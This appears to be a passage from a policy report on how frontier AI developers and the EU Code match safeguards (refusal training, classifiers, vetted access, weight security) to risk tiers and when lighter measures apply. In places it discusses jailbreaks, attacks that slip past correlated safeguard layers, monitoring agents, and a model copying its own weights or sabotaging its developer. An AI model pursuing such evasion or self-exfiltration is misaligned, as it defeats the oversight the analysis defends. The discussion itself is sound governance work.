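These objections are stronger against a permanent, detailed scale than against government involvement itself. A government could begin with cyber attacks and biological weapons, where tests are more mature, and set minimum safeguards and a limit on the harm it will accept. Developers would translate that limit into tests for their own models, with margins that a regulator could reject. For loss of control, it would be more honest to set provisional levels with a fixed date for revision than to set precise ones. Each side would then make the decisions it is best placed to make, but this depends on the regulator having enough expertise to recognise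 a weak test.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three of the bills Congress could now choose from. The draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. In the worked example, six months of expected improvement helped move Model C into a higher tier. Agencies that used the 18 months to draft their levels would have to design them for models that did not exist when they started.

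## Matching safeguards to risk tiers

Risk tiers reduce risk only when developers attach safeguards to them. Under a proportionate framework, safeguards become stricter as the tier rises, which usually makes them more expensive and more inconvenient for honest users. The four main kinds of safeguard are training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering and monitoring what people do with it, restricting who can use it, and protecting its parameters from theft.

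### Refusals, filters and vetted access

To train a model to refuse, a developer gives it examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, and rewards similar behaviour during reinforcement learning. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. But refusal is a learned tendency, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers anyway. Refusal training may be enough for a harm that the developer can correct afterwards, but it is too unreliable to be the only safeguard against a weapon that could kill thousands.

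Developers therefore add classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and estimate how dangerous they are. In plans first published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) describes classifiers that update their estimate with every token, so they can stop an answer partway through. Other classifiers check conversations afterwards, with a small model scanning everything and passing whatever looks suspicious to a stronger one.

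Screening in two stages helps because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose Model B handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them seek serious help with a biological weapon. A classifier that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. If a stronger model then reviews the flagged conversations, keeps 95 percent of the dangerous ones and clears 98 percent of the others, about 90 dangerous and 2,000 harmless ones remain. The review cuts the number of harmless conversations flagged for each dangerous one from more than 1,000 to about 22, while wrongly clearing only about 5 dangerous ones.

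Adding layers of safeguards gives less protection than it seems to if the layers share weaknesses. Three layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss 1 in 1,000 if their failures were independent. But if an attack that gets past one layer has a 50 percent chance of getting past the next, the three together would miss 1 in 40. Developers should therefore test the layers together, against people who are trying to get past all of them.

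Restricting access lets a developer give different users different safeguards. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking. Organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Claude Mythos, which has looser ones. When Fable 5 launched in June, a weaker model answered questions on some risky topics in its place, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and some of the requests passed to the weaker model were harmless.

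A developer can also start with a few users and admit more if monitoring finds no serious problems. Vetting has limits, because a developer that checks a laboratory's credentials learns little about what each of the laboratory's employees will do or whether someone has stolen an account.

### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's parameters, also called its weights, gets a copy without classifiers or account checks and can train away its refusals. In 2024 RAND defined five security levels for model weights according to the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

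| Security level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | A few days and $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | Several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisation on a routine operation | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

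Anthropic's 2024 plans include requiring more than one person to authorise access to model weights, granting that access only temporarily, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. These measures slow researchers, who need the weights every day. Protection against attacks by states also affects buildings, hardware and hiring, so a company cannot add it in the last weeks before a release.

The right security level depends mainly on inherent risk, because most other safeguards no longer apply once a model is stolen. In the earlier fraud example, safeguards reduced Model B's contribution to losses from $25 million to $5 million a year. If a stolen copy added back the full $20 million, cutting the annual chance of theft from 10 to 5 percent would save an expected $1 million a year. That might justify better access controls, but would not justify defences against a state. A model that could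 help design a new pathogen would justify much stronger security, even if its public version refused every question about biology.

### Commitments 5 and 6 of the EU Code

Commitment 5 of the EU Code requires signatories to use appropriate safety mitigations, which must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. The Code's examples include filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages. Signatories must describe in advance which mitigations each tier will need, but the Code does not prescribe a standard set. The appropriate mitigations also depend on how the signatory releases the model. Refusal training that is adequate when a company also runs its own classifiers might not be adequate for an open-weight model.

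Commitment 6 covers theft and tampering. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others it expects given its models' capabilities. It can introduce security measures in stages as those capabilities grow. The minimum goal comes closest to RAND's level 3, although the Code does not specify how skilled an insider signatories must be able to stop. Signatories must also consider that the model itself might act as an insider by copying its own weights or sabotaging its developer's work.

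### What the companies' frameworks cover

The table summarizes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta's tiers and decision procedure come from the first version of its framework, published in February 2025.

| Framework | Risk domains | Who decides | What stops release or development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Their judgement that the risk is unjustified; binding delays only in some competitive situations |
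| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cyber security; AI self-improvement | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | High: inadequate safeguards stop release. Critical: they also stop development |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; misalignment and AI research | Internal governance bodies | An inadequate argument that the model is safe to release |
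| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* 2 (April 2026) | Chemical and biological; cyber security; loss of control | A leadership team | High risk stops release; critical risk stops development |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each capability threshold with the company's own plan and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. For misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, Anthropic plans to report on the model's behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A developer might support the argument by showing that its models lack the necessary skills or that its staff would notice an attempt.

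None of the policy's thresholds concerns cyber attacks. Anthropic does test for hacking ability, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a "wider safety margin" on cyber safeguards because the model had become better at hacking. These safeguards can be as strong as those for biology, but the main policy does not specify what would trigger stricter ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability tiers in each domain. A High capability requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release, and a Critical capability requires them during development too. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. It reaches Critical if it can carry out AI research by itself or speed up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months.

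The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed persuasion from the domains that the company tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the aim as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, and the company held that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected this, pointing out that the previous version's Critical tier had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI now covers persuasion again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which sets out how the company meets Californian and EU requirements and has tiers for harmful manipulation as well as for weapons, hacking and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of the company's approach, according to OpenAI (2026).

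Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal body reviews it before release. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research, since such models can cause harm even without outside customers.

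*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, credits the update with raising security for misuse risks from level 2 to a new level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The update also added another class of capability levels and a governance section. The analysis criticises the governance section as thin and the framework for still depending on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

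In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta first identifies specific catastrophes in each domain, then assesses how much a model would contribute to them. In the 2025 version, a model was high risk if it would help significantly towards a catastrophe without making it possible, and Meta would keep such a model internal until safeguards reduced the risk. A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" the catastrophe, and Meta would stop developing it. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the new version, which adds loss of control as a domain, as broader and more rigorous.

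An outcome-based tier takes into account other obstacles to the harm, which a capability threshold can overlook. But requiring that a model "uniquely" enable the harm is a weakness, because once another company's model can enable the same attack, neither model meets the requirement. Applying the word literally would then lower the tier even though more models posed the danger.

### Chemical and biological weapons in the four frameworks

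All of these companies track chemical and biological weapons, so this domain is the easiest to compare. Google's definition below is also from its September 2025 version.

| Company | Lower tier and response | Higher tier and response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Classifiers, vetted exemptions, continual testing and security for weights | Can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. At least the same protections over a wider range of uses, plus proposals to governments for early detection |
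| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats. Safeguards and stronger security before release | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes production without people. Development stops until the company has specified Critical safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Help for groups with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm. Safety case before release and security level 2+ | No separate level |
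| Meta | Significant help towards spreading known weapons or developing new ones. No release until safeguards lower the risk | Uniquely enables one of these outcomes. Development stops |

The lower tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly the same. Both concern someone with a little scientific training and a weapon that already exists. Safeguards can therefore focus on blocking a large number of ordinary users, most of whom would give up if the model refused and the known jailbreaks failed.

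Anthropic's higher threshold covers a different kind of attacker, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates that could develop a novel weapon only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can take the specialist's place and the weapon could do as much damage as COVID-19. Such a team could spend months looking for a jailbreak or pay someone to steal the weights, so Anthropic recommends that the industry use security roughly equal to RAND's level 4, though it does not commit to this level in its own plan. OpenAI's rule is stricter as written, because OpenAI must stop development until it has worked out what Critical safeguards would be.

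Both companies measure how much a model helps against a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents the gradual drift that comes from comparing each model with its predecessor, but the comparison becomes more hypothetical every year, because volunteers in 2026 still know what they have learned from AI since 2021.

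In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. That month it also treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, but found, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of the higher one. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because no test can directly show that a model replaces one of a few hundred experts. Assessors have to infer this from smaller tasks, and a model might fail at one essential step until an update enables it to succeed.

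Developers can also loosen safeguards within a tier. In August 2026, Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85 percent fewer biology requests to reduce false alarms, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Proportionality should allow this, since refusing to answer a student's question about cell division does not make the student safer. However, the 85 percent figure does not measure how many dangerous requests now get through. A developer that loosens a filter should publish that number too, at least as a range.

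### Who can stop a release

Anthropic used to have the clearest rule. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

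The rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic now sets public safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". It also makes recommendations for the industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that overall risk depends on every developer. If the most careful company paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its influence on safety research. The policy still commits Anthropic to delays in some situations that depend on its competitors, and the company can choose to pause in any other situation.

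This is a substantial weakening, though the reasoning behind it is serious. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure is worth little, and admitting the condition beforehand is more honest. But a tier is meant to settle the response before that pressure builds. A company that waits until the threshold to decide whether to pause loses most of this benefit and has to persuade outsiders that it decided well.

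Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the explanation relies largely on the argument that other companies' models would pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose directors, must also approve it. Once a model crosses the automated research threshold, at least one outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted report.

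In May 2025, eight days before it first activated the safeguards it calls ASL-3, Anthropic stopped requiring their security measures to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees had the skill to steal the weights, and that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak could cause more easily than a theft. This argument fits the lower biological threshold but not the higher one, where a capable team might need only one stolen copy to cause serious harm.

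At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the first version of the framework, from 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower. The 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels, and the test is now whether safeguards "sufficiently minimise" the risk. That wording is harder to check than a rating, although OpenAI said the change strengthened the framework. The company can adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

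At each of these companies, the people who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's revenue. Advice from a safety team helps, but none of the four frameworks lets that team overrule the chief executive.

### Safeguards for Models B and C

If testers cannot rule out that Model B would help a novice make a known biological weapon, its developer should treat the lower biological tier as reached. It would then add biology classifiers and conversation monitoring, and protect the weights against criminals and insiders. If the tests also show that the model has little hacking ability, refusal training and ordinary account checks would be enough for that risk. Fraud needs a separate safeguard, such as a filter for messages that impersonate a company executive.

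A firm with 300 million dollars in revenue does not need to copy everything that larger companies do. A vetting programme for biologists requires staff who can judge research proposals. Model B's customers mostly want a general chatbot, so the developer could instead refuse to answer anyone's advanced questions about pathogens. Some scientists would have to go elsewhere, but the public would get the same protection at much lower cost. This approach would not work if the developer released the weights.

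In the earlier example, Model C reached its cyber-attack tier once its developer added the safety margin. Because Model C is an agent, filtering its text output is not enough. An attack may consist of hundreds of steps that each look harmless, such as reading a manual or testing a password, so the monitor has to examine whole sequences of actions.

This takes people as well as software. Suppose again that Model C takes a million actions a day, of which 100 would do harm. A monitor that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would produce about 1,100 alerts a day, enough to occupy about a dozen full-time reviewers at five minutes per alert. A company with 20 billion dollars in revenue can easily afford them. But a reviewer who reads an alert an hour later cannot undo a payment or restore a deleted database, so the agent should wait for approval before any action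 that is hard to reverse.

Model C's developer could offer hacking features only to vetted security firms, as Anthropic does with Mythos. It should apply the monitoring to its own staff as well. Securing the weights is the hardest part. A state might well want to steal Model C because it can hack automatically, so RAND's level 4 is a sensible goal. The developer should hire outside experts to attempt a theft, since buying the right equipment doesn't guarantee that it has reached that level.

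### Whether safeguards can be ready in time

All of these frameworks assume that a developer will predict when its model will reach a tier and finish the safeguards before then. For known biological weapons, this has worked reasonably well at Anthropic. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The classifiers were therefore running before there was firm evidence of that need, and staff had over a year to improve them before Opus 5.5 appeared.

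Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks in the company's biological weapons classifiers. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding faults. Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

OpenAI had less warning about hacking ability. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence came from evaluations over "the past few days", and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing so quickly, but a Critical capability requires safeguards during development, and the model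 already existed when the company reached that conclusion.

Automated AI research tests the assumption most severely, because it could make models reach every other tier sooner. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In the second case, the trend must also seem likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year makes training 9 times as effective, through 3 times as much computing power and methods 3 times as efficient, a year at double speed makes it 81 times as effective.

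In August Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

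Within weeks, Anthropic warned investors in an amended prospectus on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had. Zinner notes that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its assessment of Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, had found that this model did not meet the threshold. Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because progress can be measured only after the research that caused it. However, outsiders cannot check the forecast because the company has not published enough of the evidence.

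METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports the range of this estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot fully check these findings.

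If a model improves faster than expected, it can reach the next risk tier before the safeguards for that tier are ready. Suppose Model C's next cyber-attack tier begins at a score of 80 percent. The model scores 58 percent after the allowance for better prompting, so it is 22 points short. At the earlier rate of 5 points every six months, it would reach the tier in about 26 months, and a security programme that takes 18 months would be ready in time. At METR's central estimate of double the pace, the model would reach the tier in about 13 months, five months before the programme finishes. At three times the pace, it would take about 9 months. Test scores do not rise this evenly, but a developer can use the same calculation to estimate the latest date to start work.

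When Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, some planned safeguards were still in progress. The policy calls for ambitious security research and for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company logs all critical AI development activity and uses AI to look for threats. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

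Anthropic could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. It is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers should "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

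These steps are evidence that a leading company will slow down for safety even without a binding rule. They also show that security and alignment work had not kept up with the models. Two weeks is enough to run more tests and read the results, but not to build defences against a state. In the Model C example, a six-week delay would cover less than a third of the five-month gap.

How much a delay matters depends on which safeguard is late. If classifiers are late, a developer can, within days, withhold the risky feature or limit it to a few vetted customers. It has no similar stopgap for weights that a state could steal or for a model that might sabotage research inside the company, because both dangers begin before release. For those tiers, a developer that wants safeguards in place before the danger begins has to be willing to delay training.

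## Deciding when lighter measures are enough

A developer that applied the strictest tests and safeguards to every model and update would spend much of its money where little could go wrong. To avoid this, the Canadian Code sets a shorter list of measures for non-public systems. The EU Code eases its requirements when risk is low, for small firms, and for models less capable than one that anybody can download. Some companies' frameworks also let them weaken safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones.

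### Shorter assessments in the EU Code

Under recital (c) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the degree of scrutiny, particularly the level of detail in documents and reports, should be proportionate to the systemic risk at each point in a model's life. Under recital (a), however, signatories will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. If a model failed nearly every question on a basic biology test, even after thorough elicitation, its developer would not need a study with human volunteers. A middling score would not rule out the risk, so the developer would have to use a more advanced method, such as the study.

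The lighter tests that signatories run between full assessments need not meet the Code's usual standards for rigour, staffing and time. Signatories choose when to run these tests and justify the choice in their frameworks. They must do a full assessment before release, and again if something materially undermines the reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

Even a full assessment can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. If Model B's developer added a payment tool, its earlier findings on pathogens would probably still hold, but those on cyber attacks might not. Reusing findings in this way keeps the effort closely matched to the risk, but findings can become outdated even if the model stays the same. The Code's reasons for updating a report include better evaluation methods and serious incidents involving similar models.

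Signatories can also skip independent evaluation if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Skipping the evaluation leaves more uncertainty about the model's risk, and signatories must take this into account when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. They could, for example, use a wider safety margin.

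### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 of the EU Code lets a signatory do less if a new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". For a given risk, the reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has its report.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a signatory's own models. For another company's model, it assumes this only if the signatory has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters.
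- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in features such as tools or safeguards would materially increase the risk, and there is no other reason to expect an increase.

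Signatories must allow a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what they know about the reference model. If the new model qualifies, they can skip these duties:

| Duty | When the relief applies |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
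| Report update every six months for the most capable models | The model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the model report | The model qualifies |
| Published summary of the framework | All the signatory's models qualify |

The signatory still has to identify and analyse risks, run its own evaluations, apply safeguards and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

If Model B is its developer's first large model, the developer probably has nothing to compare it with. A competitor's open-weight model would not normally be enough, because a full assessment requires more information than the parameters provide. A later version of Model B that only wrote more politely could qualify by comparison with the first. If the new version could also run computer code, it would probably not qualify for the risk of cyber attacks, but might still qualify for the risk of manipulation.

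The rule suits small updates, but these can add up. Appendix 2 does not prevent a model that qualified by comparison from becoming the next reference model. Suppose each version of Model B gains one percentage point on a hacking test, and the developer treats each gain as minor. After 12 versions, the score would have risen from 45 to 57 percent. The developer's own risk tiers would still apply, but no outside evaluator would have had to test any of the 12 versions. Comparing each version with the last one that outsiders evaluated would prevent this.

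The public cannot easily check these comparisons either. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the Code for requiring published summaries only under limited conditions, which reduces outside scrutiny of signatories' practices.

If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. In the meantime, it must still restrict or withdraw the newer model if the risk becomes unacceptable. But a model that closely resembles the reference model may well share any fault in it, and six months is a long time to wait for an outside evaluation if it does.

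### Relief for small firms

Recital (h) of the EU Code calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), the next size up, to comply. These firms can put less detail in their model reports, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. One board member, rather than a committee, can oversee systemic risk, and the board can review risk management periodically without appointing a head of internal audit. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations and monitoring.

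None of this changes the acceptable level of risk or removes the duty to test and protect a model. The relief mostly affects paperwork and staffing, so it is easier to defend than California's revenue test, which removes the duty to publish a framework.

A small firm could easily train a model that the Code covers. The Code does not define SMEs or SMCs, but under the EU's usual definition an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either annual turnover of up to 50 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 43 million. For an SMC, the limits are 750 staff and either 150 million euros in turnover or 129 million on the balance sheet. A firm's figures generally include those of its parent company.

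If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Salaries and failed experiments could make the total several times higher, but a start-up with 100 staff, 5 million euros in sales and 200 million from investors could afford it. The start-up would still be an SME because it meets the sales limit, and it needs to meet only one of the two financial limits.

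Model A's developer, with 30 million euros in revenue, is an SME if it has fewer than 250 staff. Model A is below the threshold for systemic risk, so the relief for SMEs would matter only if the model crossed the threshold or the Commission designated it. Model B is above the threshold, but its developer's 300 million dollars in revenue exceeds the turnover limits for both SMEs and SMCs. The developer could still be an SMC if it had fewer than 750 staff and a balance sheet of no more than 129 million euros.

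### The exemption for models weaker than an open-weight model

Commitment 6 of the EU Code, which covers theft and tampering, exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The argument for this exemption depends on marginal risk. In the earlier fraud example, a stolen copy of Model B could add $20 million a year to losses, but stealing it would gain criminals very little if they could already download a better model.

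*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, using a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November.

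Suppose a company had released a closed model on 1 September, 64 days before Kimi's weights appeared, and the model scored 336 on this index. If the index determined which models were exempt, the model would have become exempt on 4 November, after about two months on the market. A model with the same score released in December would be exempt from its first day. Model B might well be in this position.

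A model at the frontier would become exempt only after a stronger open-weight model was released. Other releases on Raschka's list were between 71 (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon Ergo) behind the frontier when they came out. If Model C were as capable as the best closed models, it might therefore become exempt two to six months after release, whereas the security programme in the earlier example takes 18 months.

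Model C's developer would be unwise to wait for the exemption, because it applies to one model at a time. By the time Model C qualified, the company would probably have a stronger model to protect, often on the same networks and with the same staff. The exemption mainly benefits companies whose models are always several months behind the best.

The gap also depends on which abilities are compared:

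- For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group, reports an average gap of four months between January and May 2026.
- For hacking, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in October.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a four-month gap on short hacking tasks in mid-2026, and almost seven months on longer attacks against simulated networks.
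- *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

Two scores from the same firm, Artificial Analysis, can rank models differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the index that Raschka used. In October, Willison (2026) reported another of the firm's scores in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, with Kimi at 55 points and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 each. On that score, both closed models would have become exempt when Kimi's weights came out.

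Relying on a general score could be a serious mistake for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra has Critical hacking ability, and open-weight models seem to be furthest behind in hacking. A general score could exempt a model from security measures even though no downloadable model yet had its most dangerous ability.

The EU Code does not specify how to compare capabilities, but it tells signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. So the best reading is that a model is exempt from Commitment 6 only if a single open-weight model is better than it in every capability relevant to its systemic risks. The developer should compare the models with its own model's safeguards off, since a thief would remove them. It should also add a safety margin, which Appendix 2 requires for its comparisons but Commitment 6 does not.

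Even on this reading, the exemption is too broad. Commitment 6 also covers sabotage by the model itself, and the existence of a better open-weight model does not reduce that danger. The exemption should cover only measures against theft. An exempt provider would still need some protection under the AI Act's cyber-security duty.

The exemption also makes everyone's security depend on the least careful publisher. If a company outside the EU released an open-weight model with dangerous abilities, signatories could stop protecting all their weaker models. Some open-weight models already have such abilities. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

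### Weaker safeguards when competitors have weaker ones

Some companies apply similar reasoning to filters, refusals and other safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues reviewed 13 published safety frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) and found that at least six explicitly or implicitly measured risk against competitors' models. They think it is unclear whether the EU rules allow this for anything except security.

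OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can reduce its own safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

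Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The current version has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors. Google's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model if publicly available models with weaker security were at least as capable. Microsoft and Amazon measure how much a model adds to tools that people already have.

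Meta has moved in the other direction. In the April 2026 version of its framework, it replaced the "uniquely enable" test with a test of whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which several models can meet at once.

The case for competitor clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little if attackers can use another model. Uren (2026) applied this argument to hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Anthropic restricts Mythos to vetted users, but open-weight models are catching up.

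The harm a developer's restraint prevents depends on how many attackers switch to another model. In the fraud example, Model B's safeguards prevent $20 million in losses a year. If a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards and every blocked criminal moves to it, Model B's safeguards no longer prevent any losses. If only 60 percent move, the safeguards still prevent $8 million. Williams and colleagues suggest that some criminals would not move, because they may not know that the other model can help them or may find it harder to run. Criminals might also get more from two unguarded models than from either alone, so safeguards on one could still reduce harm.

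The argument is much weaker for accidents. If Model B's developer removed a safeguard against dangerous health advice, more people would receive such advice, whatever other chatbots told their users. The argument is weaker still for loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 percent.

A company must also establish that its competitor's safeguards are weaker. It may know the competitor's model only from published tests, and it cannot see every filter or what the developer removed from the training data. Williams and colleagues note that companies struggle to evaluate even their own models and safeguards. Commercial pressure also gives a company a reason to believe that a competitor has been careless.

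Even accurate comparisons can lower standards over time. Suppose a company blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases a similar model that blocks 80 percent. The company could drop to 85 percent and still be more protective than its competitor. If another competitor then released a model that blocked 70 percent, the company could drop to 75 percent. It would then let through five times as many dangerous requests as it did at the start. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether an increase is meaningful.

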